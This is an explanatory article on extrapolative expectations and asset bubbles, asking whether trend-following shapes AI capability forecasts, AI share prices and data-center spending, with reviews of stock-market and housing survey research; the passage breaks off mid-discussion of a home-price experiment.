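# Extrapolative expectations and bubbles in AI forecasts and investment

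## What extrapolation and bubbles are, and where AI comes in

Extrapolative expectations are beliefs about the future that rise after good recent outcomes and fall after bad ones, whether or not the evidence warrants it. Economists have used them to explain bubbles in shares and housing, where people buy because prices have been rising and their buying pushes prices up further. In artificial intelligence (AI), model capabilities, the share prices of the companies developing the models and spending on data centers have all been rising steeply. These trends raise the question of whether extrapolation is also shaping AI forecasts and spending.

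One view of the AI boom is that people have seen a few very good years and are projecting them further than they should. Another is that beliefs and prices have risen because AI's prospects have improved, so it would have been a mistake not to update. Both sides can cite the same rising trends as evidence, so much depends on what "extrapolation" and "bubble" mean.

### What people extrapolate

The idea is old. Barberis, Greenwood and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation and bubbles*, put extrapolation at the heart of the standard historical accounts of bubbles. They quote the Victorian writer Walter Bagehot, who in 1873 described savers rushing into dubious investments and then, on finding that they could resell at a profit, rushing in all the more. Their own model turns the habit into a formula. An investor's expectation of the next price change is a weighted average of past changes, and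 the weights shrink as one goes back in time. Written for any series of outcomes, it is roughly this:

expected next outcome = (1 − θ) × (x₁ + θx₂ + θ²x₃ + …)

Here x₁ is the latest outcome, x₂ the one before it, and so on. The number θ (theta), between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weights shrink for older outcomes. At θ = 0.5 the latest outcome gets half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and the next an eighth. At θ = 0.9 the latest outcome gets only a tenth. Suppose a share rose by $12 this year, by $4 last year and not at all before that. Given this history, a person with θ = 0.5 expects a rise of $7 next year, while a person with θ = 0.9 expects about $1.56.

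Any series can take the place of x, and arguments about AI switch between four of them. An investor may extrapolate asset returns, expecting AI shares to rise because they have risen, a pattern found in investor surveys. An analyst may instead extrapolate company cash flows. Shleifer (2019), in *The Return of Survey Expectations*, reports that stock analysts expect too much of companies whose earnings have grown fast. These analysts do more than extend past earnings trends, because fast-growing companies are in fact more likely than others to become exceptional successes like Google, though less likely than the forecasts imply. Chief financial officers make a similar mistake about their own firms, expecting profitability to last longer than it does on average.

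Technology forecasters may extrapolate AI capability. One measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. People who plan data centers may extrapolate demand for computing. The biggest planners work for hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta that run very large cloud data centers. Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs model that estimates AI-related capital spending at about $765 billion for 2026.

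A person can be right about one of these series and wrong about the next. Wang and Chen point to the dot-com boom. Search, e-commerce and cloud computing became central to the economy, but many internet companies of the late 1990s were dramatically overvalued relative to the cash they eventually earned. Similarly, an investor could rely on a correct forecast of AI capability and still lose money, for instance because competition between AI companies had passed the gains on to their customers.

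### When following a trend is a mistake

Trend-following means forecasting by carrying a past trend forward. Most people who expect next July to be warm do so because past Julys were warm. Trend-following is an error only when the weight a person puts on the past differs from the true persistence of the series, which is the share of a recent change that carries over into the next period.

Suppose a company's revenue normally grows by 5 percent a year, but this year it grew by 15 percent, or 10 points above normal. If true persistence is 0.3, an average of 3 of those 10 extra points will carry over into next year. A forecaster who believes persistence is 0.8 will expect growth 8 points above normal, which is 5 points more than is warranted. Anyone who knew the true persistence could have predicted this error before the year began. Luck will push the actual result up or down, but across many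 such years the forecasts will be 5 points too high on average.

The overestimate is proportionally larger at longer horizons. Two years ahead, the forecaster expects 0.8 × 0.8 × 10, or 6.4 extra points, when only 0.3 × 0.3 × 10, or 0.9, is warranted. That forecast is about seven times too large, compared with nearly three times at one year.

This is overreaction, which means moving a forecast further on new information than its persistence warrants; underreaction means moving it less. If the two numbers were swapped, so that true persistence was 0.8 and the forecaster assumed 0.3, the forecast would be 5 points too low. If the forecaster assumes 0.8 and true persistence is also 0.8, the forecast of 8 extra points is exactly right, even if it looks naive to someone who is sure that booms end.

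*Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations* (Angeletos, Huo and Sastry, 2020) provides the framework behind the example and defines over-extrapolation as perceiving more persistence than there is. The paper examines forecasts of US unemployment and inflation made by a panel of about 40 experts between 1968 and 2017. After one of the main shocks that drive the business cycle, the average forecast at first moved too little. Later it overshot, as the experts expected larger and longer-lasting effects than occurred. Angeletos and colleagues suggest that each forecaster starts with partial, noisy information and so moves cautiously. In their account, forecasters become less cautious as the news becomes clearer but still overestimate persistence, so their forecasts overshoot.

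If AI forecasters behave in the same way, a few years of forecasts that proved too low would not show that they are immune to overreaction, because they might be in the early phase. The comparison may not hold, though, since modern AI has not been through one cycle, whereas unemployment has been through many.

In an experiment, the true persistence is known because the experimenter sets it. In a large randomized study, Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (*Overreaction in Expectations*, 2023) had participants forecast artificial series of this kind. Participants overreacted to the latest observation, and did so more strongly when the series was less persistent. Extrapolation therefore does more damage when trends fade quickly. Whether it is doing damage in AI depends on how long AI's trends last, and the two camps disagree about that. The persistence of those trends has to be estimated, and a short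 history of fast growth gives only a rough estimate.

### Price, fundamental value and two kinds of bubble

An asset's fundamentals are its future cash flows and the rate at which buyers discount them. Buyers discount because a dollar that arrives in ten years is worth less than a dollar today, and a risky dollar is worth less than a safe one. Fundamental value is the sum of the expected cash flows after discounting. A bubble is the amount by which the price exceeds fundamental value. If a share trades at $130 and its fundamental value is $100, the bubble is $30.

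Economists have shown that paying more than an asset's fundamental value can be rational. In a rational bubble, buyers know that the price exceeds fundamental value and pay it in order to resell, so none of them need be mistaken. For this to make sense, they must expect the bubble, which is the part of the price above fundamental value, to grow at the return they require. If they require 8 percent a year, a $30 bubble has to be worth $32.40 next year on average. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that it bursts and disappears by then, it must reach $36 if it survives, which is growth of 20 percent. A rational bubble that might burst therefore has to grow faster than the required return for as long as it lasts.

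In a behavioral bubble, the people holding the shares are mistaken. They may be overconfident, or they may extrapolate, expecting a share that rose $30 last year to rise another $30. People who see that the price is too high do not always correct it, because betting against a rising share is risky and sometimes impossible.

Barberis and colleagues, whose own model is behavioral, give two reasons to doubt the rational theory of bubbles. Its standard versions assume that all investors are alike, so they would have no reason to trade with one another, yet real bubbles come with frantic trading. The theory also requires payoffs in the infinitely distant future to have a positive value today, and a direct test by other economists rejected this. These objections weaken the theory as an account of past bubbles but don't rule it out for AI. Some buyers of AI shares may well think them overpriced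 and plan to sell before prices fall. Evidence of a bubble would therefore not be enough to show that anyone had extrapolated too far.

### Fama's objection

Eugene Fama, a University of Chicago economist, dislikes the term "bubble". *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) quotes the definition from his Nobel lecture, an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". The decline must be predictable because prices that rise a lot sometimes fall a lot, and it is easy to say afterwards that there was a bubble. Unless somebody can identify bubbles in advance by a systematic method, the word is just another name for the fall. In a 2010 interview quoted by Econlib, Fama complained that people are always calling prices too high, and that "we anoint them" when they turn out to be right and ignore them when they turn out to be wrong.

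Greenwood and colleagues took up Fama's challenge by searching US stock market history since 1928 for every case in which an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 cases. On average, returns over the next two years were about the same as the market's, so Fama was right by his own standard. In one case, health-care shares more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978 and then rose by more than 65 percent a year for another three years.

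But the chance of a crash, meaning a fall of 40 percent or more within two years, did depend on the run-up. It was 20 percent for industries that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points, 53 percent at 100 points and 80 percent at 150 points. Both findings can be true because some industries never crashed, and those that did usually kept rising first. Industries that crashed peaked, on average, six months after their run-up met the threshold, and their prices gained another 30 percent in that time. Features of the run-up such as rising volatility, heavy issues of new shares and a steepening price path also helped identify the industries that went on to earn low returns.

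This answers part of the objection. A bubble can be partly predictable, as a raised risk, even if no one can predict when it will end. But forty cases is not many, and they are not independent, since four come from the technology boom of the late 1990s. Greenwood does not treat the warning signs as decisive. When Guo (2026), in *Are we in an AI bubble?*, asked him in January 2026 to apply them to AI shares, he gave a hedged answer of "early bubble".

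Fama's definition also excludes rational bubbles. A rational bubble pays its holders the return they require, on average, until it ends. It implies no predictable decline, so a search for predictable declines would miss it.

### Every test of a price is also a test of a model

A second, deeper difficulty is that judging a price to be wrong requires a model of fair value. Fama (1991), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, calls this the joint-hypothesis problem. Any test of whether a market prices assets correctly also tests the model that defines the correct price. When the market price differs from the model's, either the market or the model is wrong, and the test cannot show which.

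A difference of two percentage points in expected growth or required return, neither of which anyone can observe directly, can determine whether an analyst sees a bubble. For a share that will pay $5 next year, with payments that grow at a steady rate forever, the fundamental value is $5 divided by the difference between the return buyers require and the growth rate. If they require 8 percent and growth is 3 percent, the value is $5 ÷ 0.05, or $100. An analyst who accepts those figures and sees the share trading at $167 concludes that there is a bubble of $67. Another expects growth of 5 percent, calculates a value of $5 ÷ 0.03, or about $167, and sees no bubble. A third keeps growth at 3 percent but believes buyers now require only 6 percent, and also gets $167.

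Waiting to see later returns may not reveal whether high prices were a bubble. If buyers have become content with a 6 percent return, later returns will be lower than they used to be, as one would also expect after a bubble. Fama concluded that tests of this sort cannot distinguish irrational bubbles from rational changes in expected returns, and that the problem has no clear solution.

AI shares are especially hard to judge because so much of their value lies in cash flows that are years away and have no precedent. Wang and Chen note that an AI share that looks expensive may be mispriced, or the analyst's model may have left out growth opportunities or misjudged the risk. They therefore ask for several kinds of evidence together before anyone calls part of the market a bubble. This is sensible, but it only makes a wrong verdict less likely.

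Forecasts are easier to judge than prices. Anyone can score a prediction that AI will manage a certain task by a certain date by waiting to see whether it does, without a theory of discount rates. Surveys of investors also help because they record what people expect, which prices alone do not reveal. In *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, Fama told the podcast host Joseph Walker that people can always find a causal story after the fact, and that a theory deserves credit only if it is stated first and then checked against what happens.

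The two camps part on four questions:

- Have forecasters of AI capability expected too much? If they extrapolate too far, their forecasts should overshoot, above all after good years. If they have mostly been too low, the charge of overreaction is hard to sustain, at least so far.
- How reliable are the trends in capability themselves? The more persistent they are, the more trend-following is simply good forecasting.
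- Have AI share prices risen by more than fundamentals explain? Here the joint-test problem bites hardest, and each side can choose a model that suits it.
- Does capital spending on AI follow recent growth, or does it follow orders and revenue that companies have good reason to expect? A data center takes years to pay for itself, so a company that mistakes a passing surge in demand for a lasting one will go on paying for the error long after the surge has ended.

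## What stock-market surveys show about investors' expectations

Economists also survey investors, because share prices alone do not show what investors expect. In *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns*, Greenwood and Shleifer (2014) gathered six sets of survey answers about the US stock market, covering 1963 to 2011. Investors expected the highest returns after shares had risen and when shares were already expensive, although standard financial models imply that they should expect low returns at those times.

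### Six surveys made comparable

The six sources put different questions to different people:

| Survey | Who answered | Years | What it recorded | Correlation with Gallup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Individual investors, at first more than 700 a month | 1996–2011 | Optimism or pessimism about the market over the next year | – |
| Graham–Harvey | More than 200 chief financial officers (CFOs) a quarter | 2000–2011 | Expected percentage return over the next year | 0.77 |
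| American Association of Individual Investors | Its members | 1987–2011 | Bullish, neutral or bearish for the next six months | 0.64 |
| Investors Intelligence | More than 120 investment newsletters, which its editors classify | 1963–2011 | Bullish, neutral or bearish for the near term | 0.60 |
| Shiller (Yale) | Wealthy individuals | 1999–2011 | Share who expect the market to rise over the next year | 0.39 |
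| University of Michigan | US consumers, in 22 surveys | 2000–2005 | Expected yearly return over the next two to three years | 0.61 |

Only the CFOs and the Michigan consumers gave expected returns as percentages throughout. For Gallup, the Association and the newsletters, Greenwood and Shleifer calculated a score by subtracting the percentage of pessimists from the percentage of optimists. Between 1998 and 2003, Gallup also asked for an expected percentage return, which had a correlation of 0.84 with the score. They used this overlap to convert the scores into expected returns. A score of zero corresponds to an expected return of 8.5 percent.

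On this scale, Gallup's investors expected returns of 14.3 percent in January 2000, two months before the dot-com peak. In February 2009, a month before the market hit bottom in the financial crisis, they expected 3.9 percent. The 2009 figure is an estimate because Gallup had stopped asking for percentages. The conversion only multiplies and adds constants, so it preserves the direction of any change in optimism.

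Newsletters, finance chiefs and small investors tend to become optimistic at the same times. The average correlation between the surveys is 0.43, and the two negative correlations both involve the short Michigan series. If survey answers were noise, as economists often claim, there would be no reason for them to move together. People also seem to act on what they say. Money flowed into share funds when the investors Gallup surveyed were optimistic, with a correlation of 0.69.

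### How much recent returns matter

To find out what moves the answers, Greenwood and Shleifer ran a regression, which estimates how much one quantity tends to change with others:

expectation = a + b × (market return over the past 12 months) + c × log(price ÷ dividends)

The last term measures how expensive shares are. For the Gallup score, b is 89.2 and c is 26.0, and the two variables together explain 69 percent of the variation. Greenwood and Shleifer calculate that a 20 percent rise in prices over the past year adds about 1.8 percentage points to the return that Gallup's investors expect. For CFOs, who answer in percentages, both coefficients are about 3.4, so a past return of 20 percent adds about 0.7 points. Both coefficients are also positive for the newsletters (53.5 and 11.5), the Association's members (36.2 and 15.7) and the Michigan consumers (6.9 and 5.4), though each survey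 uses its own units. Shiller's wealthy individuals were also more optimistic when shares were expensive, but the past year's return had no clear effect on them.

Investors also give recent returns much more weight than older ones. Greenwood and Shleifer fitted a weighted average of past quarterly returns, of the kind described in the previous section, and found an average θ of 0.56 across the surveys. The return from four quarters ago therefore gets about a tenth of the weight of the latest one (0.56⁴ ≈ 0.10).

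Carrying 1.8 points out of 20 into next year's forecast implies a persistence of 9 percent. But the persistence of stock-market returns has historically been close to zero, and high prices relative to dividends have tended to precede low returns. Investors were therefore adjusting their forecasts in the wrong direction, though not by much in a typical year.

### Why this troubles the standard models

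Many rational models explain the market's large swings by changes in the return that investors require. In the previous section's example, a fall in that return from 8 to 6 percent raised a share's price from $100 to $167. In these models, investors worry less about risk after good times and accept lower returns, which pushes prices up. They know they are accepting lower returns, so they should tell a pollster that they expect 8 percent when the price is $100 and 6 percent when it is $167. The survey respondents instead tend to report higher expected returns when prices are higher.

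Greenwood and Shleifer tested this with three measures that economists use to estimate the returns investors require: dividends divided by price, consumption relative to what people have grown used to, and consumption relative to wealth. They also built a composite forecast from the dividend ratio and interest rates. If the models were right and everything were measured perfectly, each measure would have a correlation of +1 with the survey answers. For Gallup, the correlations were −0.33, −0.48, 0.03 and −0.57, in that order. The results for consumption relative to wealth were mixed across the surveys, but all six surveys had a negative correlation with the dividend ratio. Noisy answers cannot explain this, because noise moves a correlation towards zero without reversing its sign.

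Investors' expectations also predicted returns poorly. For each extra percentage point of return that investors in the Gallup survey expected, the market's return above the safe interest rate was about 2 points lower over the following year and 7.5 points lower over the following three years. The one-year estimate is too imprecise to rule out no relationship, but it rules out the 1-point increase that accurate forecasts would produce. The three-year estimate is statistically much stronger, but the years from 1996 to 2011 contain only about five non-overlapping three-year periods, and two crashes dominate them.

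Optimistic investors can only buy shares if someone sells to them, so price models built on these findings usually include both extrapolators and people who trade against them. Greenwood and Shleifer suggest that companies were among the sellers, since more firms went public in months when investors surveyed by Gallup were optimistic.

### Do respondents mean what they say?

The economist John Cochrane has suggested that the surveys could be consistent with rational investors if respondents report a figure already adjusted for risk rather than what they think will happen on average.

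Suppose a share is equally likely to gain 30 percent or lose 10 percent. The plain expectation is a gain of 10 percent. But the loss would probably come in a recession, when money is tight and every dollar matters more. An investor who accounts for this might weight the loss at 70 percent and the gain at 30 percent, and answer "2 percent". That answer would be a sensible basis for decisions, but reading it as a forecast would be a mistake.

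In financial theory, the expected return on every freely traded asset, after full risk adjustment, equals the safe interest rate, whatever the investor's beliefs or taste for risk. Adam, Matveev and Nagel (2020), in *Do Survey Expectations of Stock Returns Reflect Risk Adjustments?*, compared survey answers with Treasury yields over the same horizon. CFOs' expected returns were on average 3.9 percentage points above Treasury yields, and those of Gallup's investors, asked about their own portfolios, were 6.6 points above. The gap was about 5 points for both the wealthy individuals and the professional investors in Shiller's surveys. Replacing Treasury yields with mortgage rates, which are closer to what households pay to borrow, did not eliminate these gaps.

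Respondents might still shade their answers towards bad outcomes without lowering them all the way to the safe rate. Their forecasts should then be too low on average, but Adam and colleagues found no such bias. In their longest series, which combines Gallup's answers with other surveys and runs from 1987 to 2016, investors tended to be too optimistic in booms such as the late 1990s and too pessimistic after crashes, as in early 2009. Constant caution cannot explain this pattern, because it would push forecasts down in booms too.

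The same tests do qualify Greenwood and Shleifer's result. In these years, interest rates tended to be high when share prices were high relative to dividends. When Adam and colleagues subtracted the safe interest rate from the returns investors said they expected, the link between expected returns and high prices became much weaker. It remained clear in the long series of individual investors' answers but was not statistically significant for CFOs, and the professional investors in Shiller's survey mostly expected a smaller margin over the safe rate when shares were expensive. Investors may therefore have expected high returns when shares were expensive partly because interest rates were also high.

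### Do beliefs move money?

The beliefs investors report in surveys cannot affect prices much if investors don't act on them. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2019), in *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, could check whether they do because the fund company Vanguard let them link its clients' survey answers to their accounts. The revised version covers 46,419 responses from 21 survey rounds between February 2017 and June 2020. The average respondent held about $520,000 at Vanguard.

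Clients who expected higher returns did hold more shares, but the difference was small. One extra percentage point of expected return over the next year went with an extra 0.69 percentage points of the portfolio in shares. In a standard textbook model, the share of wealth an investor puts into the market is:

(expected return − safe rate) ÷ (risk aversion × variance of returns)

If stock returns have a standard deviation of 20 percent a year, their variance is 0.2², or 0.04. For an investor with a risk aversion of 4, which is in the usual range, one extra percentage point of expected return should raise the share of the portfolio held in stocks by 0.01 ÷ (4 × 0.04), or 6.25 percentage points. That is nine times the increase Giglio and colleagues observed.

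Some of the shortfall comes from careless or imprecise answers. Clients reported their expected return in two ways, and using both to reduce the error raised the estimate to 1.18. Much of the rest seems to come from inertia, taxes and doubt. Among clients who traded and checked their accounts often and said they were extremely confident, the estimate was 3.55, though with a wide margin of error. Changes in belief predicted little about when clients traded, but when they did trade, beliefs helped explain whether they bought or sold and how much.

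These are correlations, and some other trait could shape both a person's optimism and their portfolio. Laudenbach, Weber and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem with an experiment in *Beliefs About the Stock Market and Investment Choices*. They told a random half of the surveyed investors at an online bank that, historically, one period's market return had barely helped predict the next. These investors revised their beliefs about how returns persist. Months later, during the Covid-19 crash, their share purchases differed from those of the other half in the direction the information implied, which shows that beliefs about trends affect trading.

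Investors' stated expectations have only a weak effect on the average portfolio, which limits what extrapolation can explain. A model that assumes investors act fully on their survey answers will overestimate how much they buy when they become more optimistic. Investors also disagree a great deal, which the average hides. Giglio and colleagues found that changes in the average over time made up only about 5 percent of the variation in beliefs, while lasting differences between individuals made up 40 to 60 percent.

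### Extrapolating profits, or learning from experience

Investors may be extrapolating company profits, with past returns appearing to matter only because shares rise when profits do. If everyone expected profits to keep growing, they would bid prices up today until the expected return was back to normal. They would be too hopeful about companies but would have no reason to predict unusually high returns on shares. Investors who extrapolate profits could expect such returns only if others did not extrapolate them, because the price would then settle between the two groups' valuations and look cheap to the optimists.

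Most of the evidence suggests that investors' expectations respond to past returns rather than to earnings or economic conditions. In Greenwood and Shleifer's regressions, earnings growth, unemployment and interest rates had little consistent effect once past returns and the price level were included. Thesmar and Verner (2026), in *Beliefs and Stock Market Fluctuations*, repeated the comparison with data to 2024. After controlling for recent earnings, they found that a 20 percent market return raised individuals' forecasts for the next year by about 1 percentage point and CFOs' forecasts by about 0.9. After controlling for returns, they found that earnings had no clear effect on either group. The individuals in Shiller's survey were again an exception, responding to neither returns nor earnings.

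Profits still matter to what people expect, however. Giglio and colleagues found that when a Vanguard client became more optimistic about economic growth, that client usually became more optimistic about share returns too. People may not consider whether the price already reflects the good news. An investor who extrapolates growth and overlooks the price would be hard to distinguish from one who extrapolates returns directly.

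Learning from experience is harder to rule out as an alternative explanation. Someone who has lived through ten good years in the market and knows little of its earlier history could reasonably conclude that shares do well. Adam and colleagues list this as a possible source of the pattern, along with return extrapolation and learning about the trend in prices. Adam, Marcet and Beutel, in *Stock Price Booms and Expected Capital Gains*, show that investors' shifting beliefs about prices can account for much of the market's booms and busts.

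Each of these people would raise their forecast after a good year, so all of them have extrapolative expectations in the sense used here. But those who are learning should react less to each new year as the years add up, while those with a fixed habit will keep reacting as strongly. The short memories that Greenwood and Shleifer measured fit a habit better than careful learning, because a careful learner would not discard most of what happened a year ago. But the bank customers in the experiment changed their minds when they were told a simple historical fact, so at least part of their error came from not knowing it.

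### Rankings of individual stocks

Surveys about the whole market produce only one average answer at a time, and a few booms and crashes dominate the record. Comparing many stocks in the same week avoids part of this problem, because interest rates and the state of the economy are the same for all of them. *Extrapolative Beliefs in the Cross-Section* (Da, Huang and Jin, 2018) uses data from Forcerank, a website where players ranked ten stocks by how well they expected each to do, usually over the next week. The sample covers 1,045 players and 293 stocks, mostly large and well known, from February 2016 to December 2017.

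Players ranked recent winners higher. They gave the return from four weeks earlier only about 9 percent of the weight they gave the latest week's return, so they discounted older returns even faster than the investors in the market surveys did. They reacted more strongly to losses than to gains, and a bad week could still lower a stock's ranking nearly three months later. Players who worked in finance relied less on past returns and looked further back.

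Over the following week, the fifth of stocks that players ranked highest returned about 0.08 percentage points a day less than the fifth they ranked lowest. After adjusting for standard risk factors and the known tendency of short-term price moves to reverse, the gap was about 0.07 points a day, or almost 18 percent a year. A trader would have had to rebalance every week to earn this. Da and colleagues found the effect only among stocks with relatively few institutional owners, where one would expect amateurs' beliefs to matter most.

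Past returns explained about 6 percent of the variation in the rankings, so extrapolation accounted for only part of them. The remaining part also predicted lower returns, which suggests that players were making other mistakes. The contest asked about the next week, a much shorter horizon than a boom that lasts for years. Still, it provides evidence that people extrapolate even when choosing between similar companies, and that the stocks they favor tend to earn lower returns.

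### Which investors extrapolate

Newer work suggests that some forecasters don't extrapolate. Thesmar and Verner assembled forecasts from Value Line, an investment research firm, going back to 1956. Much as rational models predict, its analysts expect lower returns after the market has risen and higher returns when shares are cheap relative to earnings. Their forecasts have also helped predict subsequent returns. Individual investors' forecasts are only weakly related to Value Line's, or move the opposite way, and trading is heavier when the two groups disagree. Thesmar and Verner conclude that naive investors extrapolate returns while sophisticated ones are close to rational.

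But people's job titles do not determine which group they belong to. CFOs are financially sophisticated, yet they extrapolate in most of this research. Da and colleagues found signs that stock analysts also extrapolate when they set price targets for individual companies, but two more recent studies listed by Thesmar and Verner found that analysts' targets implied lower returns after past gains.

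The update also weakens Greenwood and Shleifer's finding that investors' optimism predicts poor returns. In Thesmar and Verner's yearly data, the one-year forecasts of individuals and CFOs did not reliably predict returns in either direction, at any horizon from one to six years. With only 23 to 36 years of answers, a real effect could easily go undetected. Another likely reason is that the market rose through most of the 2010s, so for a long time optimism was not followed by poor returns. The evidence that many investors raise their forecasts after gains is therefore stronger than the evidence that their optimism predicts poor returns.

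Investors' expectations also depend on how far ahead they are asked to look. *Forward Return Expectations*, by Gandhi, Gormsen and Lazarus, separates near-term expectations from those for later periods. In good times, near-term expectations rise for some groups and fall for others. Expectations for later periods consistently rise in bad times, and by more than investors' own later answers justify. An investor can therefore be too pessimistic about next year and too optimistic about the recovery after it. The finding that investors expect more of what they have just seen applies mainly to the year ahead.

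### What the diagnosis required

A single survey could not have shown that investors extrapolate. In January 2000, someone who expected a return of 14 percent might have had a well-informed belief that the internet would transform business. The evidence for extrapolation comes from surveys that asked the same question repeatedly and got lower answers when the market fell. Even repeated surveys settle little if the series is short. Expectations in the Michigan survey of consumers moved closely with those of Gallup's investors but against those of Shiller's, and the Michigan and Shiller series overlapped in only 17 surveys.

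Researchers also needed to compare the answers with realized returns over a period that included both booms and crashes. When Adam and colleagues looked only at Gallup's percentage forecasts for the market from 1999 to 2003, the average forecast was 14 points above the return investors later earned. Those four years alone would suggest that investors are chronically optimistic, but in the series from 1987 to 2016, the average error was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An equally short series from the late 1990s would mislead in the other direction, because investors who expected high returns in 1996, 1997 and 1998 got them.

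## What housing surveys show about buyers' expectations

House prices, unlike stock returns, have momentum. When prices in a local market rise quickly for a year, they usually do so again the next year, so buyers are right to expect it. Over longer periods the pattern reverses, and areas where prices have risen quickly for five years tend to have slower growth afterwards. Researchers can therefore use surveys of home buyers to test both whether people expect a trend to continue and whether they know how long it will last.

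### Buyers' forecasts in four US counties

Case, Shiller and Thompson (2012), in *What Have They Been Thinking?*, analyzed nearly 5,000 questionnaires from people who had just bought a home. They mailed about 2,000 questionnaires in 1988 and again every year from 2003, divided among Alameda and Orange counties in California, Middlesex County near Boston, and Milwaukee County. They chose recent buyers because those buyers' bids set prices. The response rate fell from 44 percent in 1988 to between 14 and 28 percent in most later years. Shiller and Thompson (2022) extended the series to 2021 and recalculated the earlier averages in an update with the same title.

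Buyers knew how prices had recently changed. Across the counties and years, the share who said that prices were "rising rapidly" had a correlation of 0.75 with actual price growth over the previous year. The survey also asked buyers how much they expected their home's value to change over the next 12 months, and how much per year, on average, over the next ten years. The table compares the average answers in Orange County, south of Los Angeles, with the actual changes. The ten-year outcomes are calculated from the price index that Shiller and Thompson report.

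| Survey year | Expected, next year (%) | Actual, next year (%) | Expected per year, next ten years (%) | Actual per year, next ten years (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 9.0 | 31.2 | 10.4 | 2.6 |
| 2004 | 12.4 | 18.6 | 13.3 | 1.0 |
| 2005 | 8.8 | 15.1 | 10.4 | −0.1 |
| 2006 | 5.1 | −3.2 | 8.1 | −1.0 |
| 2007 | −0.1 | −24.3 | 7.6 | −0.1 |
| 2008 | −2.3 | −19.7 | 9.0 | 3.4 |
| 2009 | 0.6 | 8.8 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
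| 2010 | 3.8 | −3.1 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| 2011 | 0.3 | −2.2 | 7.1 | 7.4 |

Home buyers in 2004 underestimated how much prices would rise over the next year, but greatly overestimated growth over the next decade. If prices had risen by the expected 13.3 percent a year, a $500,000 home would have been worth about $1.74 million by 2014. Based on the index, it was worth about $553,000.

### Too cautious about the next year

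To test the one-year forecasts, Shiller and Thompson estimated how actual price changes varied with expected ones. If forecasts were right on average, each extra point of expected growth would go with one extra point of actual growth. For the four counties together, the result was:

actual change = −4.9 + 2.07 × expected change

Buyers usually predicted the direction of home prices correctly but underestimated how much they would change, in both the boom and the crash. When buyers expected a rise of 8 percent, prices tended to rise by nearly 12 percent, and when they expected no change, prices tended to fall by about 5 percent. Shiller and Thompson also found that buyers' forecasts rose by only 0.22 percentage points for each extra percentage point of price growth over the past year.

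This is underreaction, but the evidence is clear only in Orange County, where the slope was 2.64. The other three slopes were between 1.32 and 1.84, and none was statistically distinguishable from 1. All four counties also went through the same national boom and crash, so the 72 observations carry less information than 72 independent ones.

### Far too hopeful about the next decade

In 2004, buyers across the four counties expected home prices to rise by an average of 10.5 percent a year over the next ten years. They were projecting the kind of growth they were already seeing, since a price index for ten large US cities rose by a little over 10 percent a year between 1996 and 2006.

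But part of the figure comes from respondents' confusion about the question. In a comment published with Case and colleagues' paper, the economist David Laibson argued that perhaps a quarter of respondents had given their expected total growth over ten years instead of growth per year. If everyone expected 3 percent a year but a quarter of them answered "30", the average answer would be 9.75 percent. In 2013 the researchers asked for both figures, and 22 percent of those who replied gave the same number for both. The update partly corrects for this, lowering Orange County's 2004 average from 17.4 to 13.3 percent.

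The median answer is less sensitive to this mistake. In 2004 the median buyer expected prices to rise 7 percent a year over ten years, slightly below the median one-year forecast of 8 percent. So confusion may explain why buyers seemed to expect faster growth in the long run than in the coming year. But the median ten-year forecast was still too optimistic, since prices over the next decade rose by only 1 percent a year in Orange County and 0.5 percent in Middlesex.

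Some long-run forecasts were nearly right or too low. In 2009 and 2010, Orange County buyers nearly matched the following decade's price growth, and in 2011 Middlesex buyers expected 3.8 percent a year, while prices rose about 6 percent a year. Buyers made the large errors during the boom and the first years of the crash. In 2008, they expected prices on average to slip over the coming year but still to grow 7.3 percent a year over ten years.

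Ten-year forecasts probably matter more than short-term ones for the decision to buy, because most people keep a home for years. In 2004 the annual price growth buyers expected over ten years was roughly 5 percentage points above the mortgage rate. A buyer who put down 10% and believed the forecast would expect to gain about half the deposit every year, before other costs. By 2012 the gap had almost disappeared.

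Simple extrapolation does not easily explain the timing of the decline. Orange County's ten-year forecasts fell from 13.3 to 8.1 percent between 2004 and 2006, while prices there were still rising by more than 15 percent a year. Case and colleagues suspect that talk of a bubble changed people's minds. No respondent wrote the phrase "housing bubble" in 2004, but newspapers and magazines took it up in mid-2005, and web searches for it peaked that August. The researchers could not test the idea because their data included only one such turning point.

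Professionals also gave too little weight to the possibility of a long fall in house prices. The economist Paul Willen, another commenter on the paper, reproduced a forecast that analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers made in August 2005. They saw a 30 percent chance that house prices would grow by 8 or 11 percent a year, and a 5 percent chance of a "meltdown" in which prices would fall 5 percent a year for three years. They estimated quite accurately how much investors in risky mortgages would lose if prices fell. But prices then fell about twice as fast as in the meltdown scenario.

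### An experiment with local price histories

Buyers in a booming county may be optimistic for reasons other than past price growth, such as rising local incomes. In *Home Price Expectations and Behavior* (2016), Armona, Fuster and Zafar used a randomized experiment to isolate the effect of past prices. In February 2015 they questioned 1,205 US household heads through an online survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Respondents estimated how much home prices in their zip code had changed over the past year and the past five years, and forecast how much they would change over the next year and the next five.

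About 15 minutes later, after other questions, about a third of the respondents, chosen at random, learned how much local prices had changed in 2014, according to the property website Zillow. Another group learned the change over the past five years, and a control group received no information. Everyone then made the forecasts again. Many people were surprised by what they learned, since their estimates of the past year's growth had often been several percentage points off.

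Respondents who learned that they had underestimated the past year's home-price growth raised their forecast for the next year by 0.20 percentage points for each point of error. Someone who had believed that prices rose 3 percent and learned that they rose 6 percent would add 0.6 points. Armona and colleagues found from price records for the respondents' zip codes from 1976 to 2015 that an extra point of growth in one year was followed by an average of 0.53 extra points in the next. By that measure, the same person should have added about 1.6 points.

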